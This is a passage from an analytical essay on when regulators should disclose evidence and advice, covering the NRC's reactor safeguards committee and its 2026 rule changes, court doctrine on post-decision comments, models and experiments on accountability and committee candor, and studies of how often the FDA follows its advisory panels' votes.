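Petti told the commissioners that a safety case should be clear, complete and transparent to both reviewers and the public. Harrington asked that applicants include as little proprietary material as possible in their safety cases, because people need to understand why a plant is safe. When the safety case is scattered through a long application, the committee sometimes reconstructs it in an appendix to its letter. That may be the most useful thing the committee does for outsiders, who would otherwise have to assemble the case themselves.

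Some applicants make public review difficult by marking too much as proprietary. Petti recalled that for one of the hardest letters the committee ever wrote, "everything was proprietary". The members had to get up and look at the material on a screen, and they couldn't discuss it because the meeting was open. He thought such cases were isolated, and said that some companies keep nothing back.

The consequences were worse in another of his examples. A company with a new technology had marked all of its principal design criteria as proprietary. These are the basic requirements a reactor's design must meet, such as being able to shut down safely. The committee had serious concerns about the criteria because the company wanted to depart from accepted standards for that technology without any operating experience to justify it. The agency's staff disagreed with the committee. Outside experts would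 have been most useful in such a dispute, but they couldn't read the criteria.

Information can also stay out of public view without being marked proprietary. Under a newer application format, some companies put the detailed results of their accident analysis in supporting documents that they don't file with the NRC. The staff can inspect those documents in an audit, but only the audit report goes into the record. The committee then has trouble seeing, for example, how close the plant would come to a temperature limit, and outsiders have even less information. A couple of times, the members found that a company had explained an important point aloud at a meeting but left it out of its written application, so the point appeared only in the public transcript.

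The NRC has made it easier to ask for secrecy. In a direct final rule of August 2026, it dropped its requirement that anyone asking to withhold commercial information state what harm disclosure would cause. The agency pointed out that the Supreme Court had rejected the test of "substantial competitive harm" in 2019, and it said the change preserves its balance between confidentiality and the public's right to be informed. According to the Federal Register notice, the rule was to take effect on October 26 unless it drew significant adverse comments. Companies that no longer have to describe the harm have less reason to consider whether there would be any, so unnecessary requests for confidentiality could well become more common.

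### The November 2026 rule

On November 17, 2026, the NRC published a direct final rule on the committee's functions that would write much of this narrower role into the agency's regulations. Michael Gayed (2026), who writes for investors, describes the rule in detail in *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums* and welcomes it as good for reactor operators.

The rule ends compulsory committee review of license renewals, which let existing reactors run for another 20 years. The NRC expects 85 renewals, and the Commission could still refer an unusual one to the committee. According to Gayed, the agency estimates that the change will save 87.5 hours of review and $23,000 in travel per renewal. That is about eleven working days for one person, which isn't much for a decision about two decades of operation, although the review can delay a renewal for longer than that.

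Gayed argues that the committee had become a second regulator, checking work the staff had already finished on plants with long records of safe operation. But plants with good records can still develop problems as they age. At the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, a chemical reaction has been affecting the concrete for years. The Commission referred the issue to the committee, which visited the site, held a public meeting and concluded that the owner and the staff had the problem under control. The case shows that a committee can have something useful to examine at an old plant. It also supports leaving referral to the Commission's judgment, since the Commission chose to refer this one.

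The larger saving, 73,100 hours, comes from ending the review of the NRC's whole safety research program that the committee does every three years. The committee would also lose the power to begin general studies of its own without the Commission's approval. That loss could matter more for outside scrutiny than the renewals do, because a committee that chooses some of its own subjects can raise a hazard in public that the agency would prefer not to discuss.

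Existing regulations also require the Commission to respond within 90 days if the committee recommends that the NRC write a rule. Gayed lists this requirement among the provisions that the new rule cuts back. Without it, the committee, like most federal advisers, would depend on the agency's practice of replying.

As of early December 2026, the rule is open for comment until December 17. It takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives a significant adverse comment. In the August rule, the NRC defined such a comment as one that opposes the rule and gives a reason serious enough to require a substantive response, or that shows the rule wouldn't work without a change. If the agency receives one, it withdraws the direct final rule, treats the text as a proposal and addresses the comments when it issues a final version.

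Such a withdrawal is a real possibility. On December 4 the NRC withdrew a rule that would have renewed its certification of the AP1000, a large reactor design, after an adverse comment (EconoTimes, *US nuclear regulator withdraws AP1000 certification renewal rule*, 2026). In principle, the rule about the committee is therefore more open to challenge than most of the decisions the committee advises on, because a critic with a good enough argument can stop it and get an answer.

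The challenge would come late, though. The NRC had planned to publish the rule in April 2026, according to a schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025). By June the committee had already changed its bylaws, its subcommittees and how it reviews applications. A successful comment could preserve the compulsory reviews of license renewals, but the committee could keep replacing public meetings with phone calls.

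## Theory: when publicity before a decision helps and when it hurts

The reactor committee's new habits would be hard to undo, and the theoretical case for pre-decision disclosure starts from this sort of problem. It has three steps:

1. Reversing a decision costs more than not taking it.
2. The same objection must therefore be stronger to succeed after the decision than before it.
3. So if outsiders see the argument earlier, more of their valid objections will succeed.

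### The cost of turning back

Withdrawing a drug is harder than refusing it, because patients have to change treatments and the company is left with stock it can't sell. The difference is larger for a half-built reactor. A withdrawal may also hurt officials personally, since it looks like an admission that they got it wrong. Refusals are usually easier to undo. When the FDA refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine, it could reverse that decision within days, partly because nobody had built or injected anything based on the refusal.

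Some invented numbers illustrate the second step. A product has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. Outsiders raise a certain objection to 60% of flawed products and, by mistake, to 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 products, 100 are flawed and 60 of those draw the objection, as do 90 of the 900 sound ones. When the regulator hears the objection, the probability of a flaw therefore rises from 10% to 60/150, or 40%.

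This regulator approves a product only if the probability of a flaw is below 20%, and withdraws an approved product only if that probability is above 50%. If it hears the objection before deciding, it refuses approval, but if it hears the same objection after approving the product, it does nothing.

Early publication also leads the regulator to refuse 90 sound products along with the 60 flawed ones. The 20% threshold implies that the regulator considers the harm from a flawed product four times as large as the benefit from a sound one. If a sound product provides one unit of benefit, the refusals prevent 240 units of harm and lose 90 units of benefit, for a net gain of 150 by the regulator's own values.

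The higher threshold for withdrawal can follow from the same values, without stubbornness, if each withdrawal itself does 1.5 units of harm. At a 50% chance of a flaw, withdrawing the product prevents two units of expected harm and loses half a unit of expected benefit, so the net gain of 1.5 units only offsets the harm of withdrawal. At a 40% chance, the regulator is therefore right to refuse the product before approval and right to leave it on the market afterward, and the loss results only from timing.

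The third step is the weakest because it assumes that critics can produce the same objection early. Suppose the regulator releases the full data only after approval, and critics make half as many false objections once they have the data. An objection then raises the probability of a flaw to about 57%, which is enough for a withdrawal.

| Invented results per 1,000 products | Objection before approval | Same objection after approval | Objection after approval, with full data |
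|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed products stopped | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Sound products stopped | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Net gain, in units | 150 | 0 | 37.5 |

Hearing the cruder objection in time is still worth four times as much as hearing the better one late. But the first column assumes that critics have time to work out every objection. If they have two days, and manage fewer than a quarter of the objections they could have made, publishing later with the data does better. (The table leaves out any harm a flawed product does before its withdrawal, which counts in favor of early publication.)

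An official who has privately decided to approve may already need evidence as strong as a withdrawal would require to change their mind. Disclosure at that point in effect comes after the decision, even though the approval is not yet formal.

### What courts think of late comments

Since the 1970s, American courts hearing cases about regulations have had to decide whether comments invited after a decision can replace comments invited before it. These cases don't govern drug approvals or reactor permits, but the question is much the same.

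Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a binding rule must ordinarily publish a proposal, take comments and consider them first. It can skip these steps for "good cause", when they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts have varied in how they apply that exception, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*. Agencies often issue a rule that binds people immediately and ask for comments afterwards.

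In *Open Minds and Harmless Errors*, the legal scholars Hickman and Thomson (2016) cite a finding by Congress's audit office that agencies issued 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal for comment. Agencies asked for comments afterwards on 77 major rules and then issued new final rules for 51 of them, often with changes, so late comments evidently have some effect.

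One early group of cases came from the Clean Air Act. In March 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published a list of areas that failed federal air standards. It had already missed a deadline set by Congress, so it did not ask for comments beforehand and instead gave the public sixty days to object afterwards. Six months later it reaffirmed many, but not all, of the listings. States, cities and companies sued.

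Two federal appeals courts accepted the deadline as good cause. Others rejected it and then had to decide whether the late comment period had fixed the mistake. The Third Circuit held that it hadn't, because a challenger who comments after the rule is issued must come "hat-in-hand" to an official who will probably resist change. The Fifth Circuit also worried that if late comments were good enough, an agency could skip early ones whenever it liked and reissue the rule before a court could act.

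The courts also found it hard to reverse a decision already in effect. Three of the courts that ruled against the EPA left its listings generally in force while the agency heard the challengers. The Third Circuit explained that throwing out the whole list would endanger Congress's program for controlling air pollution.

A later dispute shows how hard it is to tell whether early comments would have changed a decision. In February 2007 the US attorney general applied a new sex-offender registration law to people convicted before Congress passed it, with immediate effect and no comment period. He later took comments on a wider set of guidelines and kept the policy. The Fifth Circuit considered the missing comment period harmless, partly because the later comments had not changed the result. The Third Circuit replied that any agency could excuse itself this way by adopting the same rule twice.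 It also found that the later comments had proposed alternatives, not considered in the original rule, to registering every past offender. When an official keeps a decision after taking comments, the critics may have had nothing new to offer, or the official may no longer have been willing to change it.

The federal appeals court in Washington tried to separate those possibilities by asking whether the agency had kept an open mind. It looked for changes to the rule or careful replies to the comments. Hickman and Thomson object that an agency can write a careful reply without reconsidering anything. They want courts to presume that a rule with only late comments is invalid and make the agency prove otherwise. But they reject a complete ban on counting late comments, since an agency that gets no credit for them has less reason to invite any.

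Hickman and Thomson give a mainly psychological explanation for why late comments carry less weight. Once officials have taken a public position, they tend to favor the status quo and look for evidence that confirms it. Outsiders may expect this and not bother to comment. The judges assumed much the same about human nature without measuring it, though psychologists have tested parts of it in the laboratory. Hickman and Thomson also cite the legal scholar Stephanie Stern, who has suggested that publishing even a proposal can commit officials to it too soon. If she is right, critics should ideally be heard before the staff have drafted their conclusion, as the reactor committee now tries to do, although outsiders have less to read at that stage.

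In 2020 the Supreme Court weakened the legal version of the argument. In a case about religious and moral exemptions from insurance coverage for contraception, it upheld rules that agencies had put into force before asking for comment and then finalized with few changes. Justice Thomas wrote that the agencies had met the requirements listed in the statute and that courts could not also require them to keep an open mind. Hickman (2023), in *Textualism and the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the Court treated the comment procedure mainly as a way for agencies to inform the public, and hardly as a way for them to learn anything. She also suspects that the justices, focused on religious freedom, had not thought through the consequences. The ruling gives agencies that ask for comment late a better chance in court, but it is not evidence that their officials take late comments more seriously.

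### How an audience can make advice worse

The argument so far is that publicity helps because outsiders can tell officials something they don't know. In a separate group of formal models of how publicity affects advisers, an expert who knows that others will see the advice has a reason to give worse advice.

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat 2005) describes an expert who wants only to seem able. Neither he nor his employer knows whether he is. He gets a private clue about which of two actions is right, and the clue is more reliable if he is able. The employer always learns whether he chose correctly, but she can decide in advance whether to see which action he chose.

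In Prat's numerical example, adapted here to drug review, a reviewer must say whether a drug has a hidden defect. Half of all drugs have one, and half of all reviewers are able. An able reviewer always notices a defect, but if the drug is sound, his finding is a coin toss. A poor reviewer's finding is a coin toss whether or not the drug has a defect.

If the employer learns only whether the reviewer was right, the reviewer can improve his reputation only by being right, so he reports what he found and is right five times out of eight. Suppose the employer also sees the report. A reviewer who misses a defect then proves that he isn't able, because an able one would have noticed it. False alarms don't hurt his reputation, because able reviewers raise them as often as poor ones. A reviewer who finds no defect therefore does better to report one anyway, so honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium.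 In the equilibria that remain, the report doesn't depend on what the reviewer found. He is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and the employer learns nothing about his ability.

This happens because one kind of finding reveals much more about a reviewer's ability than the other. If able reviewers were also good at clearing sound drugs, raising false alarms at most a quarter of the time, reviewers would still report honestly and the employer would gain from seeing their reports.

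The fear of being proved wrong also discourages pretense, so openness does less harm when a decision's results are soon visible. Prat concludes that people should not learn of an intended action before they can observe its consequences. He points to Sweden, which releases working papers and internal recommendations only after officials have carried out the decision. The FDA does nearly the opposite with its staff's briefing documents. Prat's warning presumably applies most strongly to reactors, where a bad judgment may not show for decades.

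But in this model, no outsider has useful information. The employer can judge the expert but can't point out his mistake before he acts. Since the model omits the main benefit of early disclosure, we can't conclude from it that the harm outweighs the benefit.

*On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2007) models a group that decides on a project for the public. The members start with the same opinion of the project, but each has some private information about its consequences. They exchange that information and then vote. They care about the project, but they also want people to consider them well informed.

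Well-informed people tend to agree, so a visible disagreement suggests that somebody on the committee is badly informed. The members therefore present a united front, whatever they said in private. Concern for their reputations also makes the initially less promising choice more attractive, because the public assumes they needed strong information to choose it. For a regulator, this could favor either approval or refusal. If everybody expects an approval, refusing looks better informed. Visser and Swank found that members whose preferences differ considerably from those of the person with the deciding vote also manipulate their information and vote strategically.

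Opening the meeting to the public may not solve this. In a related paper on central bankers, *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) predict that committees which must publish verbatim transcripts will hold pre-meetings out of public view. The reactor committee's phone calls and closed engagements look rather like such pre-meetings, but they are weak evidence for the theory because the committee had other reasons for them, including a presidential order to do less and a wish to save time.

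In a 2007 model by the political scientist David Stasavage, constituents can't be sure that their representatives share their interests, and each representative has private information about whether a policy is good. In a public debate, arguing against what constituents already believe can look like disloyalty, so even a loyal representative has a reason to repeat the expected position. It is safer to use the information in private. Constituents then see only the joint decision, but they can learn more from it because representatives had less reason to say what was expected. The drawback is that privacy can also hide a representative's disloyalty. *Secret Government* (2021) uses arguments of this kind to reach a stronger conclusion, that legislators ought to deliberate in private.

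This model fits a patient or consumer representative on an FDA panel fairly well, but it fits the reactor committee badly because that committee's members have no constituents to please.

The model in Gradwohl and Feddersen's *Persuasion and Transparency* (2018) is the closest to the position of both committees, because its group only advises. The advisers share goals but have different information. They make a recommendation to an official who must choose between two options and whose preferences may differ from theirs. The official sees either the group's recommendation alone or what each adviser did. If the official sees the individual actions, the committee cannot provide any useful information unless its preferences are close enough to the official's.

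For example, suppose five advisers each run one test on a product. They think three passes are enough for approval, but the official wants four. If he hears only "approve" or "don't approve", they can recommend approval at three passes. He may follow the recommendation, because it could also mean that four or five tests passed.

Now suppose the official sees every adviser's report and approves if at least four of the five report a pass. An adviser whose test failed knows that her report matters only if exactly three of the other four report a pass. If they are honest, three tests passed, which is enough for her to favor approval, so she reports a pass too. Every adviser whose test failed has the same reason to report a pass, so the official learns nothing from the count.

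The result has two exceptions. Openness helps if the advisers and the official want nearly the same thing. It also helps if the advisers can prove what they know, for example by handing over the test results, because they can't misrepresent results that everyone can read.

### Papers, discussion and votes

These models concern what experts say and choose, and have little to do with the evidence in front of them.

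| What becomes public | Model that bears on it | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's evidence | None of the four | None |
| The staff's analysis | Prat | Reviewers write what an able reviewer would be expected to find |
| The discussion | Visser and Swank; Stasavage | Members hide disagreement or play to their constituents |
| Individual votes | Prat; Gradwohl and Feddersen | Votes stop reflecting what members know |

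These models therefore barely weaken the case for publishing the applicant's evidence early. Moderna was already arguing for approval in its briefing document, and it would hardly have been more frank in private. Publishing evidence has other drawbacks, such as the risk of exposing trade secrets.

The staff's analysis is a harder case because it contains both evidence and judgment. A reviewer with a vague doubt might leave it out of a public document for fear of looking foolish, or exaggerate it for fear of missing something. The privilege that lets agencies keep drafts and internal advice secret is based on the same worry. An agency could publish the tables and calculations in full and let reviewers discuss their less certain opinions internally, but then outsiders wouldn't know which doubts the staff had considered and dismissed.

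The models of discussions and votes mainly compare openness with secrecy, and they are of little help in choosing whether to publish before or after the decision. A panel member who expects a transcript to appear a year later still has a reason to perform for its readers. So someone worried about candor should want the transcript kept secret for a long time or never made. Delaying it until the day after approval would achieve very little. The exception on timing is Prat's advice to wait for the consequences before publishing, which could take years for a drug or a reactor.

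Closing FDA panels to the public wouldn't remove the problem that Gradwohl and Feddersen describe, because FDA officials attend the meetings and would still see how each member voted. To remove it, the panel would have to hide individual votes from the agency and report only an overall recommendation. The ACRS letter, which gives a single agreed view, is closer to this arrangement.

Their second exception also gives the FDA a reason to publish evidence before a panel votes. If the relevant table is in the briefing document, a panel member who doubts a drug can point to it, and anyone can check whether it supports the doubt. The vote is then not the only source of information. This only works for doubts that the published data can settle. A member who is uneasy about the quality of the unpublished raw records can still only ask the others to trust her judgment.

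## Experiments on people who must justify themselves before or after deciding

The judges who distrusted late comments assumed that officials resist changing a decision once they have announced it. Psychologists have been testing a similar assumption since the early 1980s. They ask volunteers to make a judgment, tell some of them that they will have to justify it to another person, and vary when they tell them. In this research, *accountability* means the expectation of having to justify oneself, whether or not any penalty follows.

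### Finding out before or after seeing the evidence

In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked volunteers to judge a defendant based on the evidence from a murder trial. He was studying the primacy effect, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. For example, someone who reads the prosecution's evidence first may then discount the defense's.

In a later summary, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger wrote that accountability reduced the primacy effect. People who expected to justify themselves paid more attention to all the evidence and were readier to revise their first impressions. But according to *Accountability*, Psych Safety's summary of Tetlock's early work, this happened only if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. Those who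 found out afterwards had presumably already formed an impression. Qiao and Lagnado note in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that studies of how the order of evidence affects legal judgments have had mixed results, so the primacy effect itself may not be very dependable.

A second experiment used a task with right answers. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire and asked them to predict the test-takers' other answers. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their predictions thought in more complex ways and predicted more accurately. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better. People who learned of this requirement only after reading the answers showed none of these gains.

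If this carries over to regulators, it matters whether reviewers know from the start of a review that they will be questioned. The NRC's staff know from the day a reactor application arrives that the ACRS will question them. The FDA's reviewers may read much of the evidence without knowing whether there will be a panel. A compulsory panel might therefore improve the reviewers' work even if its members contributed nothing.

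### Thinking before or after taking a stand

The 1989 experiment more closely matches the difference between disclosure before and after a decision. Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned 325 people, evidently University of California students, to eight groups and asked them about four controversial issues of the time: affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons, and capital punishment.

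Four of the groups had five minutes per issue to write down their thoughts before marking their positions on rating scales. The other four marked their positions first and wrote down their thoughts afterwards. Within each set of four, one group believed all its answers were anonymous, while the other three expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation. Of these three, one knew nothing about the listener's views, one expected a consistent liberal, and one expected a consistent conservative.

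Trained coders then scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A writer who saw only one side of an issue scored 1, and one who recognized two considerations, such as the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person, scored 3. Higher scores went to writers who explained how the considerations relate to each other.

| Expected listener | Average complexity, thoughts written before taking a stand | Average complexity, thoughts written after taking a stand |
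|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before taking a stand, those facing a listener whose views they didn't know produced the most complex thoughts. Tetlock and colleagues call this *preemptive self-criticism*, in which people who can't guess what the listener wants to hear try to anticipate objections from any side.

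People who knew the listener's views tended to shift their own views toward the listener's. On a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are more liberal, people with no listener averaged 4.80, those expecting a liberal listener averaged 5.49, and those expecting a conservative listener averaged 4.37.

Expecting to justify themselves to a listener had the opposite effect on people who had already taken a stand. They no longer moved toward the listener's views, and their thoughts became simpler and more one-sided, which Tetlock and colleagues call *defensive bolstering*. The drop in complexity was only borderline significant for people expecting a conservative listener. People who took a stand anonymously did not show this effect, so it seems to require both commitment and an audience. A regulator's officials are rarely in the anonymous position, because they nearly always expect somebody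 to ask them for reasons.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw that resembles the choice of whether to withdraw an approval. Decision makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a skeptical board.

The differences in the 1989 experiment were consistent but small in absolute terms. Even the most self-critical group averaged about 2 for complexity, below the score for recognizing both sides of an issue. The scores also measured complexity rather than accuracy, and views on capital punishment could not be marked right or wrong. The experiment therefore shows that commitment changes how people think, but not that it makes their decisions worse.

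### When accountability helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. This is most likely when people learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and when the audience:

- has views that they don't know;
- cares about accuracy;
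- cares about how they reach a judgment, and not only about how it turns out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

Under other conditions, accountability may have no effect on a bias or may make it worse. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock summed up the helpful kind as "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience."

Later work supports the warnings about accountability more than its promised benefits. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 people rated job performance, expecting a supervisor to review their ratings. Those who knew the supervisor's opinion moved toward it and became less accurate. Those who didn't know it did not think in more complex ways, so the study reproduced the earlier finding of conformity but not that of self-criticism. A chapter from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, lists benefits such as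 better-calibrated probability estimates, but also reports that accountability can make people more defensive and more easily distracted by weak evidence.

### Early warning is not early publication

These experiments vary when people learn that they will have to justify themselves, or when they take a stand, but not when anyone publishes the reasons. In the 1989 experiment, every accountable participant knew before taking a stand that the conversation would come afterwards. An official who knows from the start that her reasons will go online the day after an approval is in much the same position.

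A reliable promise to publish later might therefore produce much of the self-criticism people hope to get from early publication. This weakens one argument for disclosure before the decision, but not the argument that outsiders may know something the agency doesn't.

The findings on defensive bolstering support Hickman and Thomson's case for hearing critics early, but the experimenters measured what people wrote while preparing for a conversation, not whether a good objection changed their minds.

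Stern's worry about publishing proposals too soon also applies to FDA reviewers, who may defend a briefing document at the meeting because they have already posted it. Someone else often makes the final decision, which helps because an official who hasn't signed the analysis has less to defend when she hears objections to it, unless she has already agreed with it publicly.

### Committees that perform for an observer

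Some of the formal models predict that an audience makes committees worse at pooling what they know, and economists have tested this in a laboratory. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, had pairs of students guess the color of a jar after each student privately saw a ball as a clue. For about a quarter of the students, called "well-informed", the ball always matched the jar. For the rest, it matched 55% of the time.

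The two members exchanged messages, chatted for 90 seconds and voted. The group's choice was blue unless both voted for red. A third student, the observer, then estimated how likely each member was to be well-informed. The members' pay depended entirely on that estimate, with nothing added for a correct group decision.

The experiment involved 132 students in Zurich, who played 20 rounds under one of three rules. The observer saw only the group's decision, or the individual votes as well, or the votes and the whole discussion. The 2016 manuscript of the study gives these error rates:

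| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

In private, the members were almost completely honest about how well-informed they were. When the observer read the discussion, about half of those who claimed to be well-informed were lying. If a partner with a conflicting clue claimed to be well-informed, less-informed members always changed their minds in private, but did so less than half the time when the observer was reading.

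Keeping the discussion private while publishing the votes didn't solve the problem, although the theory predicted it would. Some well-informed members now misled their partners about the color of their ball. They had little reason to share it, since voting correctly would make them look good whatever happened to the other member.

A regulator might still prefer the open committee. If blue stands for refusing a product and red for approving it, full openness nearly halved wrongful approvals and roughly doubled wrongful refusals. Fehrler and Hughes paid observers three times as much for a correct blue decision as for a correct red one, and the observers earned more from fully open committees than from secret ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Much of this pattern comes from the rule that a committee can choose red only if both members agree. The FDA's panels have no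 such rule, although the reactor committee's habit of writing letters by consensus is somewhat similar.

Like the formal models, the experiment is relevant to whether to record who said what, but not to when to publish it, because the observer couldn't tell the committee anything useful and rated the members only after the vote. It also assumes that members care only about looking clever, whereas reactor specialists presumably also care whether the reactor is safe.

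### Whether openness makes decisions easier to accept

An agency might also publish early to win public acceptance. The Swedish political scientist Jenny de Fine Licht has tested this with invented cases. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), she and three colleagues gave people descriptions of decisions at a school and varied how much detail they included about the process.

According to the working-paper version, people were more willing to accept how a decision had been made if they could see the reasoning. Decision makers who met behind closed doors could gain much of this added acceptance by carefully explaining their reasoning afterwards. Full openness did better only when people saw a respectful and rational debate.

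De Fine Licht's thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?* (2014), reports that openness could even reduce acceptance when a decision involved life and death, so drugs and reactors may be harder cases. In another of her experiments, *Transparency actually*, 1,099 participants judged how open the process was mostly by what outside sources said about it. Its actual openness had no direct effect on whether they accepted the decision.

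These results support disclosure after the decision if an agency's aim is acceptance. But acceptance is a poor measure of whether people can challenge an argument, since a well-written explanation might persuade readers to stop looking for mistakes. The participants also had no data to check and no way to change the decision.

### From the laboratory to the agency

Most participants in the experiments on judgment and committees seem to have been students, and professionals may behave differently. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown 1999) studied advertising professionals. Accountability could push them to emphasize whatever their own colleagues and supervisors respected, rather than the most accurate information. Staff in account service and research were likely to favor numbers, while creative staff were likely to favor empathy and personal judgment. Experience evidently didn't remove the wish to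 please an audience. By analogy, an FDA statistician and an FDA physician at the same public meeting might each fall back on the habits of their own profession.

An agency also divides the work among reviewers, advisers and officials, whereas each volunteer in the experiments worked alone. This could make people less defensive, because the official who signs the decision can overrule a reviewer without admitting her own mistake. It could also make them more defensive, if nobody wants to embarrass a colleague or reopen a conclusion that several offices have cleared.

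Time is another difference. The volunteers had five minutes for each issue and committed themselves at an obvious moment, when they marked a scale. Reviewers work for months and may commit themselves gradually through memos and conversations, so an open meeting near the end may come too late. This supports the reactor committee's decision to start its questions earlier. The National Academies' chapter, which is about intelligence agencies, makes a case for field trials. A regulator could run one by randomly choosing which reviewers learn at the outset that a panel will question them.

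The most serious problem is that accountable people tend to conform when they know what their audience wants, and officials at the FDA and the NRC often know this. NRC officials know that the president wants licensing decisions made on schedule. At the FDA, the company wants approval, and patients at a hearing may ask for it too. Officials who conform may not have changed their minds. Tetlock told Beck that some people move toward an audience and then "snap back" when it disappears.

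FDA panel members face a milder version of the problem. They know before they read the papers that they will have to explain their votes, which should help. But they also learn from the staff's briefing document what one well-informed audience thinks before they have formed their own view. They could read the sponsor's data first and the staff's opinion later, although that would leave even less time for the staff's opinion to reach the public.

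Real audiences also disagree with each other. A company may want an approval this month while a consumer group wants another trial, and an official can't satisfy both by conforming. She might think harder, or she might side with whoever has more power over her career. Each participant in the 1989 experiment expected only one listener, so the experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

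## Statistical studies of FDA panels and other expert committees

FDA panel members vote on the record before the agency decides whether to approve a product, so researchers can compare votes with decisions over hundreds of meetings. Most researchers have counted how often the two match. A few have tried to find out what changes a panel's vote or an official's decision, which is much harder.

### How often the FDA follows the vote

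Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, went through the minutes of 409 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held from 2010 to 2021. Members voted on a new drug at 219 of them, on a new use for an existing drug at 59, and on a safety measure, such as a stronger warning, at 28. At 82, they didn't vote on any regulatory action.

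The team compared 298 panel votes with what the FDA had done by November 30, 2022, and found that the two matched in 262 cases (88%). Because panels and officials both favor most drugs, votes and decisions on new drugs would have matched about 62% of the time even if they had been unrelated.

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross had found more disagreement in a 2019 study of meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA acted against its panels' advice 22% of the time, usually by being more cautious than they were. Daval and colleagues found that it was usually less cautious. The main reason for this contradiction is that Zhang's team stopped counting one year after each meeting. Daval and colleagues counted both ways for new drugs:

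| New drugs, 2010–2021 | One year after the vote | By November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a positive vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Not approved after a negative vote | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| Overall agreement | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 | 5 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was more lenient | 8 | 20 |

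(The second column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced.)

A company that fails to win approval can come back with more data, but the FDA rarely reverses an approval. Over time, drugs therefore move mostly from "not approved" to "approved", so a study that counts approvals after ten years will make the FDA look more lenient than one that counts them after one year. Among the drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, which is long enough for new evidence to appear.

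The one-year count is the better test of whether officials took the advice, because they were deciding on nearly the same evidence the panel saw. In some of the lenient decisions, the FDA did overrule its panel. Panels wanted to wait for further trial results on the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib, but the FDA approved both before the results came in.

The longer count is more useful for judging disclosure. The FDA held a second panel vote on only eight drugs, all of which won the panel's support and were then approved. The 20 drugs in the bottom right of the table reached the market without a second vote. If their makers supplied new evidence, the public had no second set of briefing documents describing it before the decision.

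Zhang's team found much more total disagreement than Daval and colleagues, who found only 14% for new drugs even after one year. Follow-up time therefore doesn't explain the difference. The studies cover different years, and the teams may have classified votes differently. Daval and colleagues counted a panel as favorable if it supported approval for any use.

Classifying votes is difficult because panels often don't vote on approval itself. The consultancy McKinsey found that the FDA asked for a recommendation on approval at only 85 of 281 meetings about particular drug applications from 2001 to 2010 (cited in Gulfo, Briggeman and Gamie, 2019, *Product Approvability Recommendations from FDA Advisory Committees*). At the others, members voted on narrower questions, such as whether a drug was safe or whether it worked.

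A panel can vote one way on whether a drug has been shown to be safe and effective and another way on whether to recommend approval. In 1998 a panel considered the antibiotic Synercid for infections with a drug-resistant bacterium. It voted 7–3 that the company had not shown the drug to be safe and effective for that use, and then voted 9–1 to recommend approving it for the same use. A researcher could record the panel as either for or against the drug, depending on which vote they counted.

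### Why agreement doesn't measure influence

Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high concordance. The panel may persuade the FDA, it may predict what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organize the panel to favor the result it wants. Suppose officials have privately decided what to do about 100 drugs, and panel members who read the same evidence reach the same view on 88 of them. The concordance would be 88% even if no official looked at the votes.

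High agreement between panel votes and FDA decisions could also mean that the agency influences its advisers, because members read the FDA staff's analysis before they vote. A count of approvals doesn't measure any influence a panel has on the label or the follow-up trials.

The FDA's choice of which applications to send to panels makes the concordance figure even harder to interpret. The agency tends to convene panels for difficult applications on which reasonable people disagree, which should lower concordance. Concordance would rise, however, if the agency avoided convening panels it expected to disagree with it. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, warn that the agreement in published studies may be partly an artifact of such selection.

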